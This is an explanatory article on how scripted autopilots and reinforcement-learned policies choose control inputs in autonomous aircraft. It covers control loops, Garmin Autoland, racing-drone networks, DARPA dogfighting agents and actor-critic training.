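# How learned goal-directed policies select control inputs in autonomous aircraft

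## Scripted flight and goal-directed flight

An autonomous aircraft flies all or part of a mission with nobody working the controls. Most use scripted autonomy, in which engineers set the route, the speeds and the rules for choosing between options before takeoff, and the software carries them out. A smaller, newer group uses a neural network trained to fly, usually by trial and error in a simulator. Its designers specify a goal, such as reaching a point or getting behind another aircraft, and the network turns sensor readings into commands many times a second without a preset route. Both kinds of software control the same few moving parts.

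### How software holds an aircraft on course

Ailerons sit on the outer trailing edge of each wing and move in opposite directions. *Flight Controls*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's handbook for pilots, explains that moving the stick right raises the right aileron and lowers the left one. The left wing then lifts more than the right, and the aircraft rolls right. The elevator, on the tail, pitches the nose up or down, and the rudder, on the fin, swings it left or right. To turn, the pilot rolls into a bank with the ailerons, uses the rudder to stop the nose swinging the wrong way, and pulls the stick back to raise the elevator, because an aircraft needs more lift in a turn than in straight and level flight. Once the bank is steep enough, the pilot returns the ailerons to neutral. The ailerons set how fast the aircraft rolls, so the bank angle keeps increasing for as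 long as they stay deflected.

The effects of throttle and elevator are hard to separate because raising the nose gains height but loses speed, while opening the throttle adds to both. PX4, an open-source drone autopilot, handles this by controlling the aircraft's energy. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* describes a scheme in which thrust changes the total of kinetic and potential energy, and pitch moves energy from one to the other. The thrust an aircraft needs beyond its drag is its weight times $(\dot V/g + \sin\gamma)$, where $\dot V$ is its acceleration, $g$ is gravity and $\gamma$ is the angle of climb. A 5 kg drone flying at a steady 20 metres per second and climbing at 2 metres per second has $\sin\gamma = 0.1$, so it needs about 5 newtons more thrust than drag.

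Flight software divides this work into three layers. The inner loop moves the control surfaces to correct any difference between the aircraft's actual and intended attitude. Above it, a guidance layer turns waypoints (points on a map) into headings, heights and speeds. At the top, mission logic picks the waypoints and decides what to do if the battery runs low or the radio link drops. People often do much of this top layer's work in advance. *Navy Tests Mission Planning for Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) describes a US Navy trial on 10 September 2026 in which planners set roles, timing, authorities and limits, and software translated their plan into instructions that an MQ-20 Avenger, a jet-powered drone, could execute.

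The stack works only if each layer responds much faster than the one above it. Beard and McLain (2012), in *Small Unmanned Aircraft*, give a working rule that the lower layer should have at least ten times the bandwidth, which is roughly how fast a layer can respond. The designer of a layer can then treat the one below as if it responded instantly.

### One leg, flown by rule

For example, a small drone might be flying at 20 metres per second on a 2-kilometre leg due north from waypoint A to waypoint B. A late turn at A has left it 100 metres to the right of the line, wings level, pointing north. The simplest control law that will bring it back is a proportional law, which multiplies an error by a fixed number, the gain, and uses the result as the next command. Three of these laws in a chain are enough to return the drone to the line.

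| | Rule | At the start | A moment later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | | 100 m right of the line, heading north, wings level | 98 m right, nose 10° left of north, bank 17° left |
| Position error to heading | 0.2° towards the line per metre | 20° left of north | 19.6° left of north |
| Heading error to bank | 1.5° of bank per degree | 30° left | 14.4° left |
| Bank error to aileron | 0.2° of aileron per degree | 6°, rolling left | 0.5°, rolling right |

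By the last column, the aileron has reversed. The drone still has almost 10° to turn, but its bank is now steeper than the remaining turn requires, so the chain starts to level the wings. The drone then approaches the line, quickly at first and then more slowly as the correction shrinks with the error. The remaining distance shrinks by a little under two thirds every 14 seconds.

An engineer can work all this out before the flight, including the faults. Suppose a steady wind of 5 metres per second blows from the west. To avoid drifting, the drone has to point 14.5° left of north, but this chain commands 14.5° only when the drone is 72 metres off the line. The drone therefore settles 72 metres to the right of the line for the rest of the leg. Real autopilots correct this offset by steering according to the track over the ground, or by adding an integral term, which builds up a correction for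 as long as the error lasts.

PX4's fixed-wing controller uses the attitude error to set a desired roll rate, compares that with the measured rate in a second loop, and converts the result into control-surface deflections. It also scales the main part of the correction inversely with the square of the airspeed, because the surfaces have more effect in faster air. If the engineer tuned the controller at 20 metres per second, 6° of aileron becomes 2.7° at 30 metres per second.

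A few settings like these determine much of how a scripted aircraft flies. ArduPilot's *Navigation Tuning*, a guide to another open-source autopilot, identifies one key parameter for how sharply the aircraft turns. Its default is 20, and smaller values give sharper turns. A separate setting caps the bank angle. The drone above would also need such a cap, because at 200 metres off the line its chain would command a 60° bank. A person chose each of these settings, and anyone with access to the software can read them.

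### A long script: emergency autoland

Scripts can be much longer than three lines. Garmin Autoland is an emergency system that lands private aircraft and light jets when the pilot can't. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it engages on its own after the pilot stops responding. The system must then find a place to land.

Autoland's algorithm weighs factors such as fuel, runway length, weather, terrain and airspace, ranks the candidate runways and picks the best, all within 0.8 seconds, according to Twin & Turbine's *Garmin Autoland*. People set the weights. Garmin's test pilots vetted the algorithm's choices until they agreed with them, and each aircraft's manufacturer has the final say. For its M600, Piper wanted a runway of at least 5,000 feet but would accept 4,500 if there was no other choice. If an aircraft is already in heavier rain than its limit allows, the algorithm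 loosens the limit. The software keeps checking the weather and can switch runways until the final approach fix, the point where the last part of the approach begins, after which it is committed to the runway it has chosen.

Franklin (2021), in *Emergency Autoland*, an article for the European regulator EASA, describes more of the software's limits. The software selects from suitable airports within 200 nautical miles and normally avoids the large, congested main airports in Class B airspace. It transmits set messages on set frequencies at set intervals, but it cannot act on air traffic controllers' replies.

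Garmin Autoland still follows a script, although nobody picks the airport before the flight. Plane & Pilot's *Teaching Garmin Autoland To Think Like A Pilot* describes complex decision trees, or branching sets of if-then rules, that operate before the system activates. People wrote the rule that selects the airport, and an engineer who knew the aircraft's position, fuel and weather could trace why the system selected a particular runway.

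Autoland received its first certification in May 2020, and by mid-October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had it, nearly 250 of them as a retrofit, according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reports one recorded real-world activation in that time.

On 20 December 2025, a twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado (AIN, *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation*, 2025). The emergency systems engaged automatically, chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, flew the aircraft there and landed it. Both pilots had put on oxygen masks and stayed conscious. They were surrounded by cloud, ice and mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure, so they left the system on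 and monitored it, ready to take over.

Meanwhile the automatic radio voice was announcing "pilot incapacitation" to everyone in range. This was false, and the operator had to correct it afterwards, but the software had not malfunctioned. Franklin had published the same message four years earlier, with blanks for the distance, airport and runway, and he lists no message for a crew that is awake. Scripted software follows its script even in situations its programmers didn't have in mind.

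One landing, with two alert pilots standing by, is too little evidence to estimate a failure rate. Most of the evidence for Autoland comes from its test programme, which had completed 800 flights in the M600 by spring 2019, according to Twin & Turbine.

### The same leg, stated as an outcome

Now give the 2-kilometre leg to a system that learns. Four terms cover most of what follows.

- The **observation** is the list of numbers the system receives at each step. Here it might hold airspeed, height, heading, bank angle, and the distance and direction to B.
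- The **action** is what comes out, which on an aircraft means a control input. It could be an aileron deflection and a throttle setting, or a bank angle for the inner loop to carry out.
- The **policy** is the function that turns the observation into the action. It is usually a neural network, in effect a very long formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, its parameters.
- The **reward** is a number that the training software computes at every step to express how well the flight is going.

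Theorists join these in a loop that they call a Markov decision process. At step $t$ the aircraft is in some state $s_t$. The policy produces an action $a_t$, the physics carries the aircraft to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and a reward $r_t$ comes out. "Markov" means that the odds for the next state depend only on the present state and action, with no need for the earlier history. In the air the observation always leaves something out, since no sensor measures every gust, and theorists then speak of a partially observable process. The quantity to maximise is the total reward over the flight,

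$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $\gamma$ (here a discount factor, nothing to do with the climb angle above) is usually a little below 1, so that later rewards count for slightly less. Reinforcement learning runs this loop over and over, nearly always in a simulator, and adjusts the parameters so that $G$ rises on average. A goal-directed policy is one that engineers train in this way to achieve a stated outcome, with the manner of achieving it left to the training.

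For the leg to B, an engineer might specify only a reward. The policy earns one point for every metre it moves closer to B and loses half a point for each time step of a tenth of a second. It earns 500 points for passing within 20 metres of B and loses 1,000 for hitting the ground.

The score does not depend on the line from A to B. The points for progress add up to the same total whichever way the drone flies, because they depend only on its distance from B at the beginning and at the end. Leaving the discount aside, safe paths differ in score only because they take different amounts of time, and the difference is small. Flying straight to B is about 6 metres shorter than the scripted route, which returns to the line and follows it. At a constant 20 metres per second, that saves a third of a second, or about one and a half points out of nearly 2,000. Training might therefore settle on the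 straight path or on a shallow curve near it, with little difference in score.

The goal also does not specify a speed. The script set it at twenty metres per second, but a policy that controls the throttle scores better the sooner it reaches B. The goal places no limits on the ailerons either, so a policy that moves them from stop to stop ten times a second loses no points unless this slows the drone down.

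Leaving the prescribed path out of the reward lets the policy find a better one, but it also removes the guarantee that the drone will follow the prescribed path. If that path kept the drone clear of a hill that the simulator doesn't contain, training can't teach the policy to avoid the hill. Engineers can add penalties for straying from the path, for rough control and so on. Each penalty narrows the range of policies that training can settle on, and a heavy enough penalty for straying makes the policy, in effect, a path follower.

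An engineer can read the script's behaviour from its three gains, 0.2, 1.5 and 0.2. The policy's behaviour depends on all its parameters together, and typically no single parameter represents degrees of bank per degree of heading error.

### What "learned" and "goal-directed" leave out

Most of the networks that have flown are frozen, meaning that their parameters stop changing when training ends. The aircraft's behaviour still varies from flight to flight because the observations vary. Some networks also carry a short memory from one step to the next, so recent events can affect the output, but the parameters stay fixed. Frozen networks would not count as autonomous under the definition in *The Journey Towards Autonomy in Civil Aerospace* (2020), from Britain's Aerospace Technology Institute (ATI), which says that autonomous systems "learn and adapt their future behaviour". The report also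 separates "capture learning", which developers store and test under controlled conditions, from "on the fly learning" during operations. It rates the latter as riskier and expects early systems to learn offline.

Some neural networks do adapt in flight. The FAA handbook mentions a NASA research project, the Intelligent Flight Control System, whose neural network uses errors in the control loop to adjust for a failed control surface or a damaged airframe. Its purpose is to keep the aircraft controllable for its pilot rather than to choose a path to a goal. An adaptive network also needs different evidence from a frozen one, because it can change after testing, so the function that was tested may not be the one that flies.

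A goal-directed aircraft does not pick its own goals. Engineers write the reward formula, and a person or another piece of software enters the position of B in the observation. If that entry changes, the drone heads somewhere else, provided that its training covered similar trips. Even in the ATI paper's very ambitious vision of an aircraft that is "self-determining and self-learning" from start to finish, people define the flight's objectives. A policy can still score well on the reward formula in a way that the engineers never intended, which is a narrower problem than an aircraft choosing its own goals, but a serious one.

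A product with "AI" in its name may contain very little learned flight control. CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* describes a 2026 test flight of a Cessna Caravan controlled by Merlin Pilot, a system from the startup Merlin Labs. A language model listens to a mock air traffic controller and answers by radio, the test pilot says "Authorize", and the aircraft turns to its new course. In that account, the learned part is the one that handles speech. Ordinary autopilots have turned aircraft to a heading for decades, and the article gives no indication that a trained network controls the ailerons.

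In other systems the learned part sits in the middle of the chain. Cruceru, van Dijk and colleagues, at the Swiss company Daedalean, spent a year on a project for the FAA in which neural networks help to guide an aircraft to a runway by vision. A network in that position can supply guidance while conventional control laws move the surfaces. It therefore helps to identify which link in the chain is learned and what its inputs and outputs are. A goal-directed policy can replace only the guidance layer and send a bank angle or turn rate to an inner loop much like the one above, or it can command the surfaces and motors directly.

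## From observation to command: one step of the policy

MonoRace, racing-drone software from Delft University of Technology, commands the motors directly. The paper *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) gives most of the numbers needed to follow a single control step. The drone weighs 966 grams, has four propellers and one camera, and has to fly two laps through 11 square gates as fast as possible. Its network issues new motor commands 500 times a second, so each step lasts two milliseconds.

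### From sensors to a list of numbers

The camera takes 90 pictures a second. An inertial measurement unit measures acceleration 1,000 times a second and rotation 2,000 times a second. Neither sensor measures position. The software has to work it out from the pictures, because a position calculated from accelerations alone drifts within seconds.

The software first computes a state estimate, which gives the drone's position, velocity and attitude. A neural network marks the pixels that belong to a gate, and a geometric algorithm finds the gate's corners. Because the software has a map of the gates and their sizes, it can use four or more corners to calculate the camera's position when it took the picture. A Kalman filter then combines this position with the inertial data, weighting each by its uncertainty. Between pictures, the filter relies on the inertial data alone. At its top speed on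 the competition track, 28 metres per second, the drone travels 31 centimetres from one picture to the next.

The pictures also arrive late, because processing takes time. The filter applies each position fix to the moment when the camera took the picture, then replays the inertial measurements that came afterwards. In a simulation with a 17-millisecond image delay, this cut the typical position error from 29 to 10 centimetres. Hard turns can push the accelerometer past its 16 g limit and make its readings useless. When the readings differ too much from the predictions of a model of the drone, the software uses the predictions instead.

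The observation includes only part of this estimate: the drone's position relative to the next gate, its velocity, attitude and rotation rates, the speeds of its four motors, and the position and direction of the gate after next. Bahnam and colleagues count 24 numbers in total, although the items they list add up to 20. Measuring position from the gate makes the network's task easier because similar approaches to different gates produce similar numbers.

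What designers leave out of the observation also affects how the policy flies. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that raced against human champions. Swift's observation includes nothing about its opponent, so it takes the same risks when it is far ahead as when it is behind.

Engineers usually rescale the observation before it enters the network. A motor speed can be in the thousands while an angle in radians stays below four, and without rescaling the motor speed would dominate the early stages of training. Marquis and Farhood (2026), in *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to fly a small fixed-wing aircraft in simulation, and they scale every observation to lie between −1 and 1. A simple way to do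 this is

$$\tilde{x} = 2\,\frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}} - 1$$

If the designer expects airspeeds from 10 to 30 metres per second and scales them to between −1 and 1, 21 metres per second becomes 0.1. Angles need more care, because courses of 359° and 1° are almost the same direction but very different numbers. Marquis and Farhood instead supply the sine and cosine of the course, which change smoothly through north.

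### Through the network

The network is a stack of layers, and each layer applies the same formula to the numbers it receives:

$$h_{\ell+1} = \sigma\left(W_\ell\, h_\ell + b_\ell\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the observation, $W_\ell$ is a table of weights, $b_\ell$ is a list of constants called biases, and $\sigma$ is the activation, a function applied to each neuron's sum. Each row of the table holds one neuron's weights. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, a sideways offset from the gate of 0.4 and a sideways speed of −0.2, with weights of 1.5 and 2 and a bias of 0.1. Multiplying each input by its weight and adding the bias gives 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3. A common activation, tanh, squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1 and turns this sum into 0.29. Another, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

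A neuron without a bias or an activation is a proportional law with several inputs. The previous section's rule of 1.5° of bank per degree of heading error is such a neuron, with one input and a weight of 1.5. Several layers of these neurons could do no more than one layer, because multiplying by one table of weights and then another is the same as multiplying once by their product. The activation lets the response change with the situation, so the same sideways offset can produce a gentle correction far from a gate and a sharp one close to it.

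MonoRace's network has three layers of 64 neurons between its inputs and its outputs.

| Connection | Weights | Biases |
|---|---|---|
| 24 inputs to first layer | 24 × 64 = 1,536 | 64 |
| First layer to second | 64 × 64 = 4,096 | 64 |
| Second layer to third | 64 × 64 = 4,096 | 64 |
| Third layer to 4 motor commands | 64 × 4 = 256 | 4 |
| Total | 9,984 | 196 |

That makes 10,180 adjustable numbers, which fit in about 40 kilobytes. (The description of the network lists ReLU as the activation, but the table of training settings lists tanh for the two networks that flew the winning races.) The network runs on the drone's flight controller, a 480 MHz processor. Each two-millisecond step lasts 960,000 clock cycles and needs only about 10,000 multiplications.

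A learned policy needs little computation at each step, which is one of its practical attractions. *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that a trained network took about 7 microseconds to produce a command, while a model-predictive controller took about 1,000. A model-predictive controller simulates the next stretch of flight at every step and searches for the commands that give the best result, whereas a trained policy did its searching during training, before the flight. Either method can fill the same place in the chain from observation to command. The racing drone in *On Your Own* (Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues, 2025) finds gates with neural networks and blends camera and inertial data much as MonoRace does, but it uses a model-predictive controller instead of a learned policy to follow a precomputed path.

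### From four numbers to a movement

The outputs still have to become physical commands. For a motor, the natural scale runs from 0 (idle) to 1 (full power). MonoRace's simulator converts a command $u$ into the speed at which the motor will eventually settle:

$$\omega = \omega_{\min} + (\omega_{\max} - \omega_{\min})\sqrt{k u^2 + (1-k)u}$$

The simulator's standard values are 342 and 3,100 radians per second for the two speeds and 0.5 for $k$. With these values, half power gives about 2,030 radians per second, or 19,400 revolutions per minute.

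The motor doesn't reach that speed within the step. Its time constant in the simulator is 25 milliseconds, so in two milliseconds it closes only about 8% of the difference. The next observation includes the speeds the motors have reached, and the policy uses them to compute the next command. Because a single command has so little effect, a manoeuvre takes dozens of commands in a row, each computed from a slightly different observation.

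On Marquis and Farhood's fixed-wing aircraft, the outputs are offsets from trim. Trim is the set of surface and throttle settings that would hold the aircraft on the current part of its path in still air. If the trim setting is 1° of aileron and the network's output amounts to 3°, the command is 4°. An output of zero leaves the aircraft at its trim settings, which is reasonable most of the time. For the simplest of their networks, the whole calculation takes about 14,000 arithmetic operations and runs 25 times a second.

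The aircraft then moves, the sensors measure the result, and the loop repeats. MonoRace's network does not store a planned path. If a gust pushes the drone sideways, the next observation contains a different offset, and the network computes a command for the new position.

### How low in the chain the policy commands

MonoRace issues commands at the lowest possible level, while other policies leave more of the work to conventional software. One of these, PHANG-MAN, has roughly the same controls as an F-16 pilot. Pope, Ide and colleagues built it at Lockheed Martin for a tournament of simulated dogfights run by DARPA, the US defence research agency (*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, 2023).

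| What the policy outputs | Example | What remains for conventional software |
|---|---|---|
| A manoeuvre, such as a climb or a turn | Some earlier dogfighting agents | Flying the manoeuvre |
| Velocity and turn rate | Drones that follow trails or streets | Attitude, thrust and motor speeds |
| Total thrust and rotation rates | Swift | Setting the motors to achieve those rates |
| Aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle | PHANG-MAN, 50 times a second | The F-16's own flight control system |
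| Motor commands | MonoRace, 500 times a second | Only the electronics that drive each motor |

At the top of the table, engineers can write and test every manoeuvre in advance, and the policy can only choose from that list. This is a strong protection, but it rules out any tactic that needs a manoeuvre not on the list. Pope and colleagues criticise earlier dogfighting agents for this limitation.

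A policy that commands velocity, or heading and speed, can choose any path, while the software beneath it can still prevent the aircraft from banking too steeply. That software also deals with the particular aircraft's weight and motors, so the same policy can move to a different drone without much trouble. However, this approach limits agility, because a velocity command doesn't account for what the aircraft can physically do at that moment. *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza, 2022) reviewed velocity-commanding drones that had flown in the real world, and only one had gone faster than 3 metres per second. Velocity control also depends heavily on the state estimate, because the software can't hold a velocity without measuring it.

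Swift's network instead sets the total thrust and the rates of roll, pitch and yaw, as human racing pilots do with their sticks. The steps leading to a command resemble MonoRace's. A stereo camera and inertial sensors give a running estimate of motion, a neural network finds the corners of the gates, a Kalman filter combines the two, and a two-layer network turns the result into a command. The delay from sensing to command is 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert human pilots. An inner loop then compares the requested rotation rates with the gyroscope's readings and adjusts the motors to match. This loop keeps the drone from tumbling, but it has no information about the ground, so it will accurately carry out a requested roll even if the roll leaves the drone upside down at a height of one metre.

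PHANG-MAN's four controls give it a similar amount of freedom. In both the simulator and the aircraft, the F-16's flight control system converts stick inputs into movements of the control surfaces, so the network doesn't have to calculate how far each surface should move. It still has to make every decision a pilot would, including whether to pull up before reaching the ground.

With motor commands, the network must also keep the drone level. The MonoRace simulator's coefficients imply that the drone hovers with all four motors at about 1,260 radians per second. But at equal speeds the front and rear pairs don't quite balance, so the drone starts to pitch at about 15 radians per second squared and would tip by 17° in a fifth of a second. MonoRace's network has to correct this imbalance at every step, whereas an inner loop would correct it without the policy's involvement.

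The benefit of taking on this work is speed, since motor commands can go from zero to full power in a single two-millisecond step. An inner loop also becomes unpredictable when the motors are near their limits and can't produce the rotation it commands, and a racing drone spends much of its time near those limits. Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025) add in *SkyDreamer* that a motor's response is generally easier to simulate than an inner loop's, which helps because the policy learns in a simulator.

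Direct access to the motors also lets a policy damage them. An early MonoRace policy switched the motors almost entirely between minimum and maximum power, which overheated them. The SkyDreamer team saw the same behaviour, and both teams had to change the training to discourage it.

The evidence on which level of command is best has shifted. In a 2022 benchmark, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza compared policies that had the same observations and network design and differed only in their commands: velocity, thrust with rotation rates, or the thrust of each rotor. Commanding thrust and rotation rates worked best overall. Those policies were much more agile than the velocity policies and performed better than the rotor policies when the aircraft differed from the simulation. One of them flew a real drone at over 45 kilometres per hour. Three years later, MonoRace reached 100 kilometres per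 hour with motor commands. The two results are compatible, since MonoRace's training varied the simulated drone very widely, including the effect of each motor. The benchmark's result is best read as showing how much harder motor commands were to get right with the methods of 2022.

### PHANG-MAN's three policies and their selector

An agent can also contain several policies. PHANG-MAN has three that fly the aircraft, each trained separately with a different reward. The control-zone policy manoeuvres for the area behind an opponent's tail, where a pursuer is hard to shake off. The aggressive shooter attacks from any side, including head-on, and takes some risk to get close shots, which do more damage. The conservative shooter gives equal weight to shots at any distance and tries to hold a position where it can keep scoring.

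A fourth network, the selector, scores the three policies ten times a second and picks the one with the highest score. The chosen policy then controls the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle for five steps of 0.02 seconds each. The selector needs less information than the three policies, so its observation leaves out accelerations and the positions of the control surfaces.

Each flying policy is a wide, shallow network with a single layer of 12,288 neurons. The connections from that layer to the four controls alone number 49,152, nearly five times the total number of parameters in MonoRace's control network.

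Pope and colleagues froze the three policies before training the selector. Otherwise, the selector would have had to learn to choose among policies whose behavior kept changing. Freezing also makes the agent modular. If the agent keeps losing in a certain kind of situation, engineers can train one more policy for that situation and then retrain only the selector.

Unlike the sub-policies in many hierarchical systems, each of the three policies can fight a whole engagement alone, which made it possible to test whether the selector adds anything. In 100 simulated fights against the aggressive shooter, the version of the policy mixture that entered the tournament final won 65 and lost 16, with the rest drawn. Against the conservative shooter, it won 62 and lost 26. The mixture was clearly better than either shooter alone, at least in these head-to-head fights.

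Switching between policies creates a new risk, because a sequence of individually safe choices can end somewhere unsafe. Pope and colleagues had trained each policy to stay above the minimum altitude of 1,000 feet, but they worried that the selector might combine the policies in ways that took the aircraft too low, so they also penalised low flight when training the selector. The danger looks small in their tests. The one version whose selector had no such penalty lost 3 of 300 fights by breaking the altitude limit. Of the twelve versions with the penalty, three lost the same number of fights this way and two lost more.

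PHANG-MAN finished second in the tournament. In the final, it often broke off a close attack to take up a better position when the opponent had very little health left. Neither its observation nor its reward included the opponent's health, and Pope and colleagues concluded that they had inadvertently trained it to give away fights it had nearly won.

### Random in training, repeatable in flight

The networks described so far produce one command for each observation. But during training, the output of most of them defines a probability distribution, usually a bell curve for each control, and the training software draws the command from it at random. If the curve for a motor is centred on 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, about two thirds of the commands will fall between 0.50 and 0.70.

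Training needs this randomness because it works by comparing the results of different commands. A policy that always gave the same command in the same situation would produce no evidence about the alternatives. When the commands vary, the software can find that those near 0.65 tend to lead to higher rewards than those near 0.55, and shift the centre of the curve towards 0.65. Some methods, including those used to train PHANG-MAN and SkyDreamer, also give the policy a bonus for staying random, so that it doesn't settle too early on the first approach that works.

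The policy no longer needs to explore in flight, and random variation in its actions would only make the controls jitter. Engineers therefore usually use the most likely action, which is the centre of the distribution if it is a bell curve. Verraest and colleagues set the spread to zero when they evaluate and fly SkyDreamer, and report that this makes the control smoother.

The same observation should then give the same command, but in practice this isn't guaranteed. Pope and colleagues ran identical networks on identical inputs with two types of graphics processor and got outputs that differed by about one part in a million. They suspect that the processors round numbers differently. At 50 steps a second, the differences grew until some simulated fights had a different winner. To remedy this, the team cut the inputs to six decimal places and the commands to two, both in training and in use,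 which removed the digits that differed between processors.

### When one observation is not enough

A policy can't infer some facts from a single observation. In the previous section, a west wind of 5 metres per second pushed a drone off its line. Suppose the policy receives only the drone's position, heading and airspeed. At any one instant, these are the same with or without the wind. But two observations a second apart are enough to detect it, because the drone was pointing north and moved 5 metres east.

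The simplest remedy is to give the policy recent history as well as the current observation. In the 2022 benchmark, the input to each policy includes the drone's last ten states and the corresponding commands. From these, a network can detect, for example, that the drone has been accelerating less than its commands should produce, which suggests a heavier load. PHANG-MAN receives a more compact history, the change in many of its measurements over the past ten steps, or a fifth of a second. With a fixed window, the policy loses any information older than the window.

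A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, instead of a fixed window. It updates the hidden state at every step from the old hidden state, the new observation and the last command. Training determines what information the hidden state holds. In SkyDreamer, this includes information about the individual drone. In simulated tests with randomly varied drones, Verraest and colleagues could read the maximum motor speed from the hidden state after about one second of flight, before the drone reached the first gate.

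This memory helped on a real flight with a failing battery. The maximum motor speed fell from 3,200 to 2,200 radians per second, lower than any value in training. The hidden state's estimate of that speed also fell, and the drone adjusted its path and completed all five laps. This was a single flight, though, and some of the other estimates drifted over the course of simulated flights of 2,000 steps. The team had trained the memory on sequences of at most 256 steps.

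### Flying without a separate state estimate

SkyDreamer uses its memory in place of the first half of MonoRace's chain, so it has no corner-finding algorithm, geometric calculation of position or Kalman filter. Ninety times a second, a single trained system turns images into motor commands, an arrangement engineers call end-to-end.

SkyDreamer's camera image first passes through a separate network, which reduces it to a mask, a 64 by 64 grid of black or white pixels showing where the gates are. The policy network receives this mask, the rotation rates from the gyroscope, the speeds of the four motors, and the positions of the next few gates. It doesn't use the accelerometer, so it avoids MonoRace's problem with overloaded readings. One part of the policy network compresses the inputs, the recurrent part updates the hidden state, and a last part turns the result into four motor commands.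 This takes 1.3 milliseconds on the drone's computer, plus about 3 milliseconds for the mask.

SkyDreamer has an advantage over a chain of modules because it learns to interpret images and choose commands together, so its policy can learn to fly in a way that suits imperfect vision. MonoRace trains its control network as if the state estimate were perfect, which it never is in flight. SkyDreamer's trained policy also turns the drone to keep the gates in view, although its reward has no term for where the camera points. MonoRace had to add a penalty to get that behaviour.

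An ordinary end-to-end network gives engineers no intermediate estimates to check. If MonoRace hits a gate, by contrast, an engineer can look up the software's estimate of the drone's position and see whether the estimate or the control was at fault. Verraest and colleagues addressed this problem by training an extra part, a decoder, to reconstruct the drone's position, velocity and physical characteristics from the network's hidden state, using true values from the simulator. In simulated flights, the decoded position was typically within 10 to 15 centimetres of the truth. Engineers can also replay a recorded flight through a corrected network to see whether an error has gone away.

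The decoder's output reveals less about why a command was chosen than a state estimate that the controller actually uses. MonoRace's commands depend on its estimated position, so a wrong command can be traced to an error in that estimate. SkyDreamer's commands come from the hidden state, and the decoder reads position from that same state separately, so the decoded position can be accurate even when the command is bad.

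SkyDreamer acts on the decoded position only to keep track of upcoming gates. Ordinary code uses the position to detect when the drone has passed a gate, then moves the list of upcoming gates along by one. Without that list, the drone couldn't distinguish two parts of the track that look the same to the camera. Originally, the list advanced once the decoded position was level with the gate. On one real flight, the decoded position never got that far, so the list didn't advance and the team had to abort. They then changed the threshold so that the list advances when the decoded position is still 15 centimetres short of the gate.

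## How training turns a goal into control choices

A policy network starts with random weights, and training adjusts them to raise the total reward. This is hard because a command's consequences can come much later. If a simulated racing drone hits a gate, the mistake may have happened half a second earlier, which is 50 commands in MonoRace's simulator. The training software has to determine which of those commands to change from the reward alone.

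### Passing the score back in time

The return is the total reward from a given step onwards, with later rewards discounted by the factor $\gamma$ as before. The value function $V(s)$ is the average return from state $s$ if the drone keeps following the current policy. The value is high when the drone is heading for the middle of a gate and low when it is heading for the frame, even if it hasn't hit anything yet. Nobody can calculate these averages exactly, so a second neural network, the critic, learns to estimate them from simulated flights. Engineers call the policy network the actor, and methods that train the two together are actor-critic methods.

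With a critic, the software can judge a command after one step instead of waiting for the end of the flight:

$$A_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

This estimates the command's advantage, which is how much better it turned out than the policy's average command in that state. Suppose the critic values the current state at 10.0. The drone rolls left, earns 0.3 points and reaches a state with a value of 10.2. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the roll was worth about 10.4 in total, 0.4 better than average, so the update makes rolling left in similar states a little more likely. If the new state had a value of only 9.5, the advantage would be about −0.3, and the update would make the roll less likely.

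The critic learns from the same comparison. The software moves the critic's estimate for each state towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Over many flights, low values spread backwards from a crash, first to the states just before it and then to earlier ones. Once they reach states where the drone could still have turned away, the updates start to favour turning away. To speed this up when training PHANG-MAN, Pope and colleagues included up to half a second of actual rewards before adding the critic's estimate.

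The critic stays behind when training ends. In flight, the actor turns observations into commands without estimating any future reward.

### How far ahead the policy acts

With a discount factor $\gamma$, a reward $k$ steps away counts for $\gamma^k$ of its full amount. These weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which engineers use as a rough horizon in steps. At 50 steps a second, $\gamma = 0.99$ gives a horizon of 100 steps, or 2 seconds, and $\gamma = 0.999$ gives 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds.

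| Time until the reward | Weight at 0.99 | Weight at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 61% | 95% |
| 2 seconds | 37% | 90% |
| 4 seconds | 13% | 82% |
| 10 seconds | 0.7% | 61% |
| 20 seconds | 0.004% | 37% |

Suppose a fighter can earn 1 point now by following its opponent into a dive, but will lose 5 points four seconds later for flying too low. With a discount factor of 0.99 per control step, the later loss counts for only 0.7 points, so training favours the dive. Raising the factor to 0.999 makes the loss count for 4.1 points, so training favours breaking off.

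Rewards and penalties lose weight gradually with delay, so those beyond the horizon still count. Even at a discount factor of 0.99, a 100-point penalty four seconds away would count for 13 points, enough to prevent the dive. A distant reward can also determine the policy's choice when no nearer reward competes with it, as long as the critic's errors are small by comparison.

With a discount factor of 0.999, the software needs many more flights to separate a command's effect from luck. The return covers 20 seconds, so it depends on about a thousand later commands and, in a dogfight, on the opponent's commands too. The same command can therefore lead to very different returns.

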